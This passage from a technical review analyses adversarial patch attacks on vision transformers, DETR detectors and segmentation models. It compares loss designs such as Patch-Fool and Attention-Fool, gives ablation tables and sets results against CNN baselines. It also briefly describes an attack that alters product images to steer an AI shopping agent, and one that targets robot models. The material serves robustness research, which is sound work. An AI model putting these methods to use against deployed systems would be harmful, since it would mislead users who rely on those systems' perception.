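where L_CE is the cross-entropy, p is the attacked token, and the sum runs over every query i in every head and layer. Fu and colleagues set α to 0.002. That looks negligible, but DeiT-B has 12 layers, 12 heads and 197 queries. If attention is even, the sum is 144 and adds 0.29 to the loss. Complete capture everywhere would bring it to 28,368 and add 57, whereas the cross-entropy of a uniform guess among 1,000 classes is only 6.9.

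The two parts of the loss can pull the pixels in opposite directions. To deal with this, Patch-Fool borrows PCGrad from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), a method for training one network on several tasks. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, and PCGrad then removes from each the part that opposes the other. Patch-Fool applies the correction in one direction only, leaving the cross-entropy gradient g intact and correcting the attention gradient h of each layer:

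h ← h − (g·h / ‖g‖²)·g, if g·h < 0

For example, if g is (1, 0) and h is (−2, 3), the corrected h is (0, 3). A small step in this direction still raises the patch's attention and, to first order, no longer lowers the cross-entropy. The Adam optimiser then updates the pixels, for 250 steps in all.

With a single patch, adding the attention term strengthened the attack on DeiT-B only when the attack also resolved the term's conflicts with the cross-entropy. The model kept 22.1% accuracy under the cross-entropy alone, 63.5% when the attention term was simply added, and 19.0% with the conflicts resolved. A patch can evidently draw attention without causing an error, because attention determines only how much of the patch's content the other tokens receive, and that content still has to be harmful. With only 768 numbers to set, an attacker who increases the attention may make the content less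 harmful, or the reverse. More pixels ease this conflict, and with four patches all three versions of the attack reduced accuracy to 0.1% or less.

Summing raw attention weights also brings back the flat region of softmax. Each query contributes to the gradient in proportion to a(1 − a), where a is the share of its attention that goes to the patch. A query that gives the patch e⁻¹⁰ of its attention therefore contributes about 5,500 times less than one that gives it half. As a result, optimization mainly increases attention from queries that already give the patch about half and has little effect on those that give it almost none.

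### Attention-Fool rewards the logit

Attention-Fool avoids this by stepping back to the quantity before softmax. For one head, its loss is the average logit of the attacked key p over all n queries:

L_head = (1/n) · Σᵢ sᵢₚ = q̄·kₚ/√d

This is the key's score against the mean query q̄, the same quantity that makes capture possible. Its gradient with respect to the key is q̄/√d, so the loss moves the key along the mean query, with a gradient of the same size however much attention the key already has.

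Before computing the logits, the attack divides the queries of each head by their average length and does the same for the keys. It then combines the heads with a smooth maximum, the logarithm of the sum of exponentials:

L_kq = log Σ exp(L_head)

Lovisotto and colleagues apply it to the heads within each layer and then to the layers, which is equivalent to applying it once to all 144 heads of ViT-B. They chose it over an average because they feared that an average would reward many slight changes instead of the capture of a few heads. A variant replaces the average over queries with the logit of the class token's query, since the classifier reads only that token. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) applies L_kq, with an adjustable weight, to models that label every pixel.

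| | Patch-Fool | Attention-Fool |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | The most attended token in layer 5 | Fixed in advance |
| Attention term | Sum of attention weights | Mean logit, with normalised queries and keys |
| Pull from one query | Proportional to a(1 − a) | The same at any weight |
| Combining heads and layers | Plain sum | Smooth maximum |
| Combining with the cross-entropy | Removes conflicting parts | Plain sum |
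| Optimiser | Adam | PGD, with or without momentum |

The logit also has weaknesses as an objective. It doesn't depend on rival keys, and raising it still improves the objective for queries that already attend mostly to the patch. The logarithm of the attention weight a, which neither attack uses, would be a natural compromise. Its derivative with respect to the logit is 1 − a, which is close to 1 when a key receives almost no attention and falls toward 0 as the query's attention concentrates on that key.

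### Removing the parts one at a time

Without the normalisation, Attention-Fool nearly fails. It leaves ViT-B with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 0.1% with the normalisation and 85.0% on clean images. DeiT-B keeps 78.3%, compared with 19.3% with the normalisation. Cross-entropy alone, with the same optimiser, lowers ViT-B's accuracy to 3.1%, so adding the unnormalised attention term makes the attack much weaker.

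Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that the raw losses of different heads are not comparable. The smooth maximum makes this problem worse because it weights each head by the exponential of its loss. If one head's average logit is 10 higher than another's, it gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the attack ends up optimizing for the head with the largest logits, regardless of how that head affects the classification. Large raw logits probably also outweigh the cross-entropy, as the plain sum did in Patch-Fool.

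A hard maximum, which counts only the highest-scoring head or layer, shows what happens when the attack concentrates on one place even with the normalisation on:

| How the attack combines heads and layers | ViT-B accuracy | DeiT-B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth maximum over both | 0.1% | 19.3% |
| Average over both | 0.1% | 17.5% |
| Best head in each layer, smooth maximum over layers | 3.3% | 36.6% |
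| Smooth maximum over heads, best layer only | 15.6% | 27.1% |
| Best head in the best layer | 45.5% | 58.5% |

Capturing one head out of 144 is usually not enough to do damage, because the residual connections and the remaining heads still carry the image's content. An attack therefore probably has to capture many heads at once. The optimisation may also contribute to the failure, since a hard maximum can switch from one head to another between steps and undo earlier progress.

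The average does as well as the smooth maximum, contrary to what its designers feared, probably because normalisation keeps the logits small. With d = 64, a key of average length must have a mean logit between −0.125 and 0.125 after normalisation. The exponentials of any two heads then differ by at most 28%, so the smooth maximum is little more than an average. Normalisation matters far more than the choice between the two.

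Lovisotto and colleagues also aimed the loss at one layer at a time. The table gives the accuracy that each model kept:

| Target layer | ViT-T | ViT-B | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.1% | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 17.2% | 0.8% | 22.1% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 18.4% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 25.4% |
| All layers | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 19.3% |

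The best layer to target varies by model, and an attacker could not predict it in advance. In ViT-B, layer 1 is the best target and layer 2 is by far the worst, even though layer 2 has the second-largest singular value of the first six layers. The singular value, which measures how strongly a head can amplify a change, is therefore a poor guide to which layer to attack. A head may be easy to capture but have little effect on the label, or capturing it may require pixels that make the patch's content less harmful. Targeting every layer avoids having to choose one, though in some models a single layer works slightly better, such as layer 8 in DeiT-B.

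The class-token variant is more dependable than averaging over all queries. The two perform equally well on ViT-B, but on DeiT-B the class-token variant lowers accuracy to 13.1%, compared with 19.3% for the average and 16.8% with no attention term. The attacker therefore doesn't always need full capture, in which most queries attend to the patch. It may be enough to divert the one query whose output the classifier reads, though a key that matches this query will often match many others, because queries share a common direction.

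Part of the ordinary attack's weakness is unrelated to attention. Lovisotto and colleagues added momentum to PGD, so that each step followed a running average of past gradients. With the cross-entropy loss alone, this lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 13.5% to 3.1%, while adding the mean-logit term without momentum lowered it only to 5.0%. On DeiT-B, momentum lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 16.8%, and the mean-logit term without momentum had almost no effect. An evaluation that relies on plain PGD may therefore overestimate robustness both because it lacks momentum and because its loss doesn't target attention. Patch-RS, which uses random search instead of gradients, was weaker still, leaving ViT-B at 49.8%.

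### Before and after softmax

To compare the two losses, Lovisotto and colleagues ran Patch-Fool's loss with their own optimiser and patch position. It left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy and DeiT-B with 52.9%, against 0.1% and 19.3% for the mean logit. They take this as confirmation that attention weights are a poor target for optimisation. But Patch-Fool's loss also did much worse than cross-entropy alone, as it did in Fu and colleagues' tests when they left conflicts between its two parts unresolved. A poor balance between those parts could explain some of the gap.

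A cleaner test comes from *Corrupting Attention* (2026), which changed only the space in which the attack pursued its target. The victim was DETR-R50, a version of the DETR detector, and the attack used faint changes across the whole image instead of a patch. One target, dispersion, makes a query spread its attention evenly over all keys. The other, re-ranking, reverses the order of the logits, so that the most attended key becomes the least attended. The figures are mAP, a measure of detection quality, which was 42.1 without an attack:

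| Target | Pursued before softmax | Pursued after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 0.97 | 7.96 |
| Re-ranking | 1.28 | 7.45 |

The attack minimised the squared distance to its target. Suppose a query has 1,000 keys, so even attention gives each a weight of 0.001. A key with a weight of 0.3 then has a squared error of about 0.09, while a key with a weight of 0.0001 has a squared error of less than a millionth. A loss computed after softmax therefore depends almost entirely on the few strongest keys, and the derivative of softmax further shrinks the gradient for the others. If the loss is computed before softmax, a key with a very low logit can be as far from its target as one with a very high logit, so the attack acts on both.

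The result supports using logits, but for a different task. No key captured attention in this test, and the attack had only ten steps, which puts a loss that starts slowly at a disadvantage. Even the weaker version removed more than four-fifths of the detector's score.

Some newer attacks still optimise attention weights. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) trains a patch against robot models. Its objective rewards increases in the patch's share of attention relative to the clean image, counting only queries from words that bear on the robot's action. It also penalises increases elsewhere in the image and requires the patch's increase to exceed the largest of these by a set margin. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) alters a product picture so that an AI agent shopping on a website chooses that product. Its loss is the picture's share of the attention that the agent's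 output gives to the screenshot, counting only heads that give the screenshot more than 5% of their attention.

That threshold is meant to save effort on irrelevant heads, but it also drops many of the heads where the softmax gradient would be weakest. A target that covers many tokens also starts with a larger gradient than a single token does. If a region already holds 5% of a query's attention, the derivative of that share when all the region's logits rise together is 0.0475, about nine times the derivative for a single average token among 197.

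## What the attacks do to image classifiers

A single adversarial patch the size of one token can make many vision transformers misclassify most images, if the attacker knows the model's weights and makes a new patch for each image. In 2021–22, four research groups ran this attack on transformers and on ResNets, the most widely used family of convolutional networks, to find out which are easier to fool. The transformers usually were, but the gap varied widely with the position of the patch, the strength of the attack and the training of the models.

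### Four comparisons with convolutional networks

Gu and colleagues matched the models most carefully. They chose two models of similar size, DeiT-small (22 million parameters) and ResNet50 (25 million), and trained them with the same recipe on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The models reached similar accuracy (79.9% and 78.8%). One adversarial patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet50 on 30.6%. Two patches raised these rates to 95.4% and 59.3%. In a smaller matched pair, one patch fooled DeiT-tiny on 63.3% of images and ResNet18 on 39.4%. Successful attacks also needed fewer steps on the transformers, with an average of 294 for DeiT-small and 455 for ResNet50.

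The ranking reversed when the damage was not adversarial. Gu and colleagues applied 15 kinds of natural corruption, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen squares of the image. With 96 of the 196 squares corrupted, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of images and ResNet50 misclassified 18.2%. The attention maps suggest this was because DeiT gave the corrupted squares little weight, while ResNet treated them like the rest of the image. Weighting squares by their content helps a model ignore noise, but it also lets an attacker design a patch that attracts attention.

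Fu and colleagues tested published models on 2,500 images and put the patch on the square that seemed most influential in each. They report that DeiT-S was 16.3 points less robust than ResNet-50, although their detailed results show accuracies of 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50, a gap of almost 18 points. Their largest pair of models barely differed when attacked with one patch trained on the cross-entropy alone, with DeiT-B keeping 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-152 keeping 22.6%. A clear difference appeared only with two patches, which reduced DeiT-B to 1.3% and ResNet-152 to 7.4%.

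Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, used 300 images and chose the square where the loss was most sensitive to the pixels. Under attack, accuracy was 17.3% for DeiT, 19.9% for ResNet-50 and 49.5% for ResNet-101. DeiT was less than 3 points below ResNet-50, which was about 30 points below ResNet-101.

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with the patch fixed in the top left corner, then repeated the test with the patch in the centre. The table gives the results of all four studies as robust accuracy. The figures for Gu and colleagues are approximate conversions from fooling rates.

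| Study | Position of the patch | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Varied | DeiT-small, about 31% | ResNet50, about 55% |
| Fu and colleagues | Chosen for each image | DeiT-S, 6.3% | ResNet-50, 24.0% |
| Joshi and colleagues | Chosen for each image | DeiT, 17.3% | ResNet-50, 19.9% |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | Corner | DeiT-B, 13.1% | ResNet50, 49.0% |
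| Lovisotto and colleagues | Centre | DeiT-B, 11.7% | ResNet50, 31.1% |

The transformer is less robust in every row, but scores for the same convolutional architecture range from 20% to 55%, a wider spread than most of the gaps between the two columns. Training accounts for some of this variation. When Gu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on a set of very small images, one patch fooled a version with a technique called weight standardisation 51.3% of the time. Adding group normalisation raised the rate to 71.1% and left the accuracy on clean images almost unchanged.

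Fu and colleagues also found that whether DeiT-S or ResNet-50 is more robust depends on how much the attacker may change the square. When the attacker could change only about 25 of its 256 pixels, DeiT-S kept 69.0% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 57.0%. With about 150 pixels, DeiT-S fell to 26.8% and ResNet-50 to 30.7%. Limiting the size of each pixel's change had a similar effect. When no pixel value could move by more than 32/255, DeiT-S kept 45.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 35.2%. With a limit of 128/255, DeiT-S fell to 14.5% and ResNet-50 to 24.6%. This fits the geometry of capture, in which the attacked token's key has to move a long way towards the mean query.

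ResNet-50 looked weaker than DeiT-S when Fu and colleagues tested faint patches, but Gu and colleagues found the transformer still slightly easier to fool. With changes of at most 8/255, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-S on 4.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 2.9%. Fu and colleagues did not match the training of their models, and they aimed at the most sensitive square, which hurts ResNets in particular. Either choice could explain their result.

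Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, narrowed but did not close the gap between DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18. Fu and colleagues trained both models against faint changes to whole images. Accuracy under one patch rose from 4.0% to 22.5% for DeiT-Ti and from 12.7% to 23.5% for ResNet-18. With two patches, accuracy was 6.3% for DeiT-Ti and 11.6% for ResNet-18.

### How much the attention objective adds

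Lovisotto and colleagues' full results compare momentum with the attention objective on more models. The table shows accuracy with the patch in the corner. "384" marks models that take 384×384 images, and the attention objective here is the class-token variant.

| Attack | ResNet50 | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-B | DeiT-B-384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 85.0% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
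| Plain PGD | 55.1% | 13.5% | 31.2% | 36.0% | 58.8% |
| PGD with the attention objective | – | 2.6% | 13.0% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| PGD with momentum | 49.0% | 3.1% | 13.2% | 16.8% | 41.7% |
| PGD with both | – | 0.1% | 1.9% | 13.1% | 40.6% |

On the ViT models, the attention objective and momentum each lower accuracy by about the same amount, 10–11 points for ViT-B and 18 for ViT-B-384. Comparing the new objective only with plain PGD would therefore miss that momentum, a standard improvement to the optimiser, provides a similar gain. With momentum already in place, adding the objective still lowers ViT-B-384's accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%.

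The DeiT models give much weaker support. The objective adds little to plain PGD on either model, and on DeiT-B-384, adding it to momentum changes the outcome for a net 11 of 1,000 images. With the patch in the centre, adding the objective weakens the attack on that model. Accuracy is 42.3% with momentum alone, 45.9% with the class-token objective added and 48.9% with the mean-logit objective added. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture, so training must be what makes attention such an effective target in ViT-B.

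The objective also did little for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Lovisotto and colleagues tried to turn every image into ImageNet's class 0. On DeiT-B, momentum raised the success rate from 14.1% to 75.2%, and the class-token objective added 1.9 points. The best attack on ViT-B succeeded 43.6% of the time, slightly more than the 38.9% on ResNet50. Almost any patch content can displace the evidence for the right label, but a targeted patch must also supply evidence for the chosen one, which drawing more attention doesn't do. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest another reason, that the two parts of the loss need a different balance when the attacker minimises the cross-entropy for a target class, because that cross-entropy cannot fall below zero.

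### Position and resolution

Moving the patch from the corner to the centre lowers ResNet50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1% under the momentum attack. Under the strongest attack on each transformer, the same move barely changes ViT-B's accuracy, from 0.1% to 0.2%, and lowers DeiT-B's from 13.1% to 11.7%. Gu and colleagues saw the same contrast when they mapped the fooling rate for every square. The rate was similar across the image for DeiT but highest near the middle for ResNets.

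Gu and colleagues tested whether this pattern arose because photographs usually have their subject in the middle. ResNet18 was still most vulnerable at the centre when the main object was in a corner, and DeiT-tiny was still about equally vulnerable everywhere when the object was central. Gu and colleagues suggest that a central pixel reaches more units of a convolutional network than an edge pixel does, whereas every token in a transformer can interact directly with every other.

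Moving the patch from the corner to the centre reverses one of the rankings. With the patch in the corner, ResNet50 is more robust than every transformer that Lovisotto and colleagues tested under their strongest attacks. With it in the centre, DeiT-B-384 keeps 42.3% accuracy under its most damaging attack and ResNet50 keeps 31.1%. The comparison favours DeiT-B-384, because the patch covers a smaller share of its larger input. But dilution among more tokens cannot be the main reason DeiT-B-384 resists the attack, because ViT-B-384 has just as many tokens and its accuracy falls to 2.6% or less with the patch in either position.

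### Alignment with the token grid

The single-token results above for 16×16 transformers all come from token-aligned patches. When Gu and colleagues placed the patch at random, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. A 16×16 patch at a random offset usually overlaps four tokens and on average covers about 56% of the one it overlaps most, so the attacker no longer fully controls any token. The rate is still well above ResNet50's 30.6%, so alignment explains only part of the transformer's weakness.

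Shrinking the patch has a similar effect. Lovisotto and colleagues kept its top left corner on the grid and reduced its width:

| Patch width in pixels | Share of the token's area | ViT-B accuracy | DeiT-B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 0.1% | 13.1% |
| 14 | 77% | 1.9% | 24.2% |
| 12 | 56% | 6.3% | 39.2% |
| 10 | 39% | 22.3% | 52.8% |
| 8 | 25% | 50.1% | 65.3% |

Joshi and colleagues used five patches, each smaller than a token, to compare architectures and found that the transformers did at least as well as the ResNets. As the patches approached the size of a token, the ResNets became more robust than the transformers.

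An attacker can make a patch that works at a random offset, but a finished patch does not tolerate being moved off its original alignment. Gu and colleagues optimised patches for one position and then shifted them without further training:

| Shift | DeiT-small fooled | DeiT-tiny fooled | ResNet50 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel sideways or down | 0.3% | 2.3–2.5% | 0.1% |
| 16 pixels sideways or down | 8.1–8.4% | 28.4–29.2% | 0.2–0.3% |
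| 32 pixels sideways or down | 3.9–4.3% | 17.3–18.2% | 0.4–0.5% |

Shifting the pattern by one pixel can produce quite a different token, because the matrix that turns a square into a token now multiplies almost every pixel value by a different weight, and one edge of the pattern moves into the neighbouring square. A 16-pixel shift moves the whole pattern into the next square, where the same matrix produces the same content vector. Only the position vector and the surroundings change.

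Gu and colleagues describe the realigned patches as still highly effective, which overstates their effect. On DeiT-small, the rate drops from 61.5% to about 8%, so most of the patch's effect depended on its exact position in that image. Fu and colleagues found a similar decline with distance on DeiT-B and DeiT-S. A patch made for the central square did noticeable damage in neighbouring squares and little in distant ones.

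### Local windows and fixed mixing

Two other architectures help show whether global attention is responsible. Swin is a transformer in which each token attends only to others in the same small window. The windows shift from layer to layer so that information can still spread. In the usual version for 224×224 images, the first layers divide 3,136 tokens into windows of 49, so a patch that captured one whole window would reach less than 2% of the tokens. All the tokens share a window only in the last stage, after the network has merged them into 49.

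Gu and colleagues found Swin about as hard to fool with one patch as convolutional networks, which they attribute to its windowed attention. LeViT, which combines convolutional layers with attention, fell between the convolutional networks and the ordinary vision transformers. But local attention does not make a model more robust in general. When Fu and colleagues made faint changes to whole images, limited to 0.001 per pixel value, Swin-T kept 38.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for the similarly sized DeiT-S and 35.0% for ResNet-50.

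MLP-Mixer cuts the image into the same 16×16 squares as ViT but has no attention. It combines the resulting tokens using the same learned weights for every image. A patch can therefore change the content it sends to other tokens but cannot increase the weight that content receives. One patch fooled an MLP-Mixer model on 31.4% of images, almost the same rate as for ResNet-50. In the tests by Joshi and colleagues, MLP-Mixer kept 26.9% accuracy, more than DeiT or ResNet-50.

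These comparisons support the explanation that attention is the weak point, but they do not isolate it as the cause. Gu and colleagues take the Mixer result as confirmation. Mixer divides the image into squares as DeiT does, so that division is unlikely to be the cause. But Mixer and Swin also differ from DeiT in other ways, and ResNet-101 did far better than ResNet-50 although both combine information in the same way.

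### Newer models and larger patches

The studies of 2021–22 used the first generation of vision transformers. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, included a recent one, Meta's DINOv3, which learns general image features without human labels. They adapted four models of the same basic design to decide whether a picture contained a person, and attacked them with patches meant for clothing. During optimisation they rotated, resized, sheared and creased the patch, varied its brightness and moved it around the image. These are the rates at which the models then missed a person:

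| Model | Original training | People missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | Self-supervised, the forerunner of DINOv3 | 99.97% |
| ViT-B | Labelled images, smaller collection | 66.40% |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 65.17% |
| ViT-B-in21k | Labelled images, larger collection | 40.04% |

Cools and colleagues' experiment is too weak to establish their conclusion that more training data and the improvements in DINOv3 make a model more resistant. The patches covered 30–60% of the image and could simply have hidden the person, and the experiment didn't compare them with a patch of random noise. DINOv3 also missed 31% of people in one test without an attack, although another table in the paper gives it 94.2% accuracy on clean images. An unknown part of its 65% may therefore be ordinary error.

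Cools and colleagues present their results as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they apparently optimised a separate patch for each transformer, so the method transferred rather than the patches themselves. The experiment did not measure attention, and DINOv3's resistance to a patch that covers a single token remains unclear.

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, attacked several standard classifiers with more realistic patches, 32 or 64 pixels wide. They trained a generator to alter a natural-looking picture until the classifier output a chosen class. They used a separate ResNet-50 to find where the image held the most evidence for that class, and placed the patch there. With 64-pixel patches, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. With 32-pixel patches, which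 cover about 2% of the image, it still succeeded on 99.3% of images with Swin-B, 98.4% with ViT-B/16 and 97.8% with ResNet-50. Swin's advantage against one small patch evidently does not extend to larger, well-placed ones.

The position of a 32-pixel patch mattered a great deal. Placing it at random reduced success to 2.7% on ViT-B/16 and 5.0% on ResNet-50. Choosing the position by evidence helped except on ViT-B/32, whose tokens are 32 pixels wide. On that model, the patch succeeded on 33.4% of images at the position chosen by evidence and on 98.0% in the centre. In the centre of a 224×224 image, a 32-pixel patch covers exactly one of the model's tokens, while a patch placed by evidence will usually straddle several. Alignment with the tokens is therefore a plausible explanation, though Kazoom and colleagues do not test it.

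The attack could achieve these high success rates without capturing attention. On most models, a classifier also assigned the generated patches to the target class when they were shown alone, so the model may simply have classified the object in the patch. Kazoom and colleagues call the attack black-box, meaning it works without access to the model's internals. But their generator learns from the probability that the victim model assigns to the target class, and the training procedure as written needs gradients through that model.

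### Transfer and printed patches

The single-token patch rarely works on an image or model it wasn't made for. When Gu and colleagues moved such patches to other images, the patches fooled DeiT-small 2.1% of the time and DeiT-tiny 6.4%. Patches made on one model fooled another at most 2.2% of the time. Patches 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image, fooled DeiT-small on 13.4% of new images.

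To make a patch that works across images and positions, an attacker has to optimise it for many of them at once. When Gu and colleagues did this, recognisable parts of the target object appeared in the pattern for both DeiT and ResNet. That resembles Brown and colleagues' explanation that their toaster patch fools the classifier by being a very salient object.

Patches made for older convolutional networks have little effect on transformers. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied ten patches that other researchers had optimised against AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. Average accuracy fell from 82.7% to 60.9% on ResNet-50, but only from 85.1% to 82.7% on ViT-B/16 and from 85.7% to 83.7% on Swin-Tiny. The test does not show how well universal patches made for these transformers would work.

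Printing a token-aligned patch would be harder still. If a 224-pixel image shows a scene two metres wide, one token corresponds to about 14 cm and one pixel to about 9 mm. Moving the camera by a few millimetres could misalign the patch, and the printer and lens would also alter the pixel values. The attacker could optimise for such variation, but the result would no longer be the precise patch that produced the results above.

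Most of the available physical tests are of object detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports high success rates for printed patches in real scenes. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a much smaller trial of one printed patch against the YOLOv5 detector under four conditions. The detector classified the original bottle as a chair when viewed from the front and as a television monitor when viewed at a slight angle. It still recognised two other bottles but misplaced their bounding boxes.

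## Object detectors, segmentation models and sparse attention

A classifier makes one decision about an image, so a patch only has to corrupt that decision. An object detector must find and label every object, and a segmentation model must label every pixel. A small patch in one corner can ruin their output only if it affects distant parts of the image, which global attention makes possible. Many newer detectors use sparse attention, where each query attends to only a few locations, so attacks on them have to work differently.

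### DETR and its score

DETR's convolutional backbone, usually a ResNet with 50 or 101 layers (R50 or R101), turns the image into a coarse grid of feature vectors, one for each 32×32 block of pixels. These vectors are the tokens, and every token attends to every other in a six-layer encoder. The decoder starts from 100 learned vectors called object queries, which attend to each other and to the encoder's output. It turns each query into a labelled box or "no object". DETR has no class token. Because the backbone's convolutions mix neighbouring areas, a patch affects several tokens.

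Researchers score detectors by mean average precision (mAP). They measure how well a predicted box fits a true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A prediction is correct if its label is right and its IoU reaches a threshold. Accepting less confident predictions raises recall (the share of true objects found) but usually lowers precision (the share of predictions that are correct). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class, and mAP is its mean over all classes. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 kinds of object, the main score also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Scores run from 0 to 100.

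### A patch in the corner

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked four versions of DETR on 100 COCO images. They scaled each image so that its shorter side was 800 pixels, which gives at least 625 tokens. Two versions, marked DC5, have a grid of twice the resolution and at least 2,500 tokens. The patch was at most 64 pixels wide, covered less than 0.64% of the image and sat near the top left corner. The attack targeted the key of the single token centred on the patch. To avoid counting purely local damage, the researchers ignored every predicted or true box that was more than half covered by the patch.

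The output part of the loss pushed all predictions towards "no object" to suppress detections. The attention part was the mean logit of the target key in the highest-scoring head of the first encoder layer. On classifiers, targeting only the best head in the best layer had been the weakest choice. Lovisotto and colleagues expected DETR to be different because its backbone can produce very large activations. The standard DETR normalises after each attention layer instead of before it, so the first layer computes its queries and keys from activations that have not been rescaled.

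These are the mAP scores with the 64-pixel patch after 1,000 steps of PGD:

| Model | No attack | Output loss | Attention loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 21.0 |
| DETR-DC5-R50 | 54.3 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| DETR-R101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.05 | 2.07 |
| DETR-DC5-R101 | 56.7 | 34.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

On DETR-R101, a patch optimised with the attention loss alone, without any information about the detector's output, removes almost every detection. On DETR-R50, the attention loss alone is only slightly better than the output loss alone, and with a 48-pixel patch it has no advantage (42.2 against 42.1). Across three patch sizes and four models, the attention loss alone beat the output loss alone in 9 of 12 cases. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that fooling attention is enough to fool DETR, which fits the R101 models much better than the R50 ones.

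Patch-Fool, by contrast, showed that a patch could draw attention in DeiT-B without changing the label. Large activations may explain the difference. In DETR, the keys and values come from the same backbone features, so a token with activations large enough to draw attention from most queries probably also has a very large value vector. That vector could outweigh the content that the residual connection preserves, whatever the vector represents.

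The finer grid gives little protection. With four times as many tokens, the attacker's key needs a logit lead only ln 4, or about 1.4, larger. Under the combined attack, DETR-DC5-R50 scores well below DETR-R50, and DETR-DC5-R101 scores only two points above DETR-R101. Lovisotto and colleagues did not run the attack on a convolutional detector, so the experiment shows that DETR is fragile but not that it is more fragile than older designs.

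### How far a patch reaches in a segmentation model

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so its output shows how far a patch's effect reaches. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the model and a reference assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages the results over classes.

The reference for the score is normally the true labelling. In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan and colleagues instead used a labelling chosen by the attacker, so a high score means the attack succeeded. They placed a 150×150-pixel patch in the lower right corner of images from ADE20K, a collection of scenes labelled with 150 classes. One target labelling, Permute, keeps the outlines of the scene but replaces each true label with one that does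 not occur in the image. The other, Strip, divides the image into stripes of such labels, regardless of what the scene contains.

| Attention | Segmentation head and backbone | Permute | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | UPerNet, ConvNeXt | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| None | FCN, ResNet-101 | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| None | FPN, PoolFormer | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Local | UPerNet, Swin | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Local | SeMask, Swin | 29.3% | 26.1% |
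| Global | Nonlocal, ResNet-50 | 40.4% | 38.7% |
| Global | Segmenter, ViT | 74.6% | 64.2% |
| Global | UPerNet, DeiT | 79.2% | 85.1% |

An attacker who controlled only the pixels under the patch would score a few points. If the shorter side of the image is 512 pixels, a common choice for ADE20K, the patch covers at most 8.6% of the image. Attacks on models without attention score about that much or less, so the attacker seems to control little beyond the patch on those models.

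The three UPerNet models make the best comparison because they share a head, the part that turns the backbone's features into labels. Under Permute they score 5.9% without attention, 20.8% with local attention and 79.2% with global attention. Two hybrids help to separate the effect of attention from that of other transformer features. PoolFormer is built like a transformer but averages neighbouring tokens instead of attending to them, and the patch has little effect on it. Nonlocal applies global attention to the features of a convolutional network, and it is much more vulnerable than FCN. The models still differ in size and training, and the scores are not precise. Nonlocal's Strip score is 38.7% in one table of the paper and 28.7% in another.

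This experiment tests how far a patch's influence reaches, a broader question than whether one key can capture most queries. Yuan and colleagues used DAG, an older attack with no attention term, and their patch covers an area of almost 90 tokens of 16×16 pixels. Capture alone cannot explain the Strip result, because a fully captured head sends nearly the same vector to every position, while stripes require different labels in different places. Distant tokens must therefore either attend to different parts of the patch or combine its content with information about their own position.

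The patch's position made only a modest difference. On SegFormer, a transformer with global attention, the Permute score was 46.6–49.3% with the patch in a corner and 52.4% with it in the centre. Patch size mattered more, and the score rose from 31.7% for a 100-pixel patch to 55.6% for a 175-pixel one.

Mao and colleagues found with Swin classifiers that local attention can have the opposite effect when an attacker adds faint noise to a whole image. Citing this result, Yuan and colleagues suggest that a classifier with global attention can use evidence from elsewhere when noise spoils the most informative region. A segmentation model has to label every region, so global attention also exposes each region to the patch. Yuan and colleagues propose Max Attention Suppression, which limits the weight that any key can receive.

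### Deformable attention

Global attention compares every token with every other, which becomes expensive on large images. Deformable DETR and many later detectors avoid the cost with deformable attention. For each query token, a learned linear map turns the token's features into a few offsets Δpₖ, and another turns them into scores that softmax converts into weights Aₖ. The head then reads the feature map x at the chosen points:

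output = Σₖ Aₖ · W · x(p + Δpₖ)

Here p is the query token's reference point, normally its own position, and W is the value matrix. The standard model samples four points at each of four scales, or 16 points per head, while a 768×768 image has more than 12,000 tokens.

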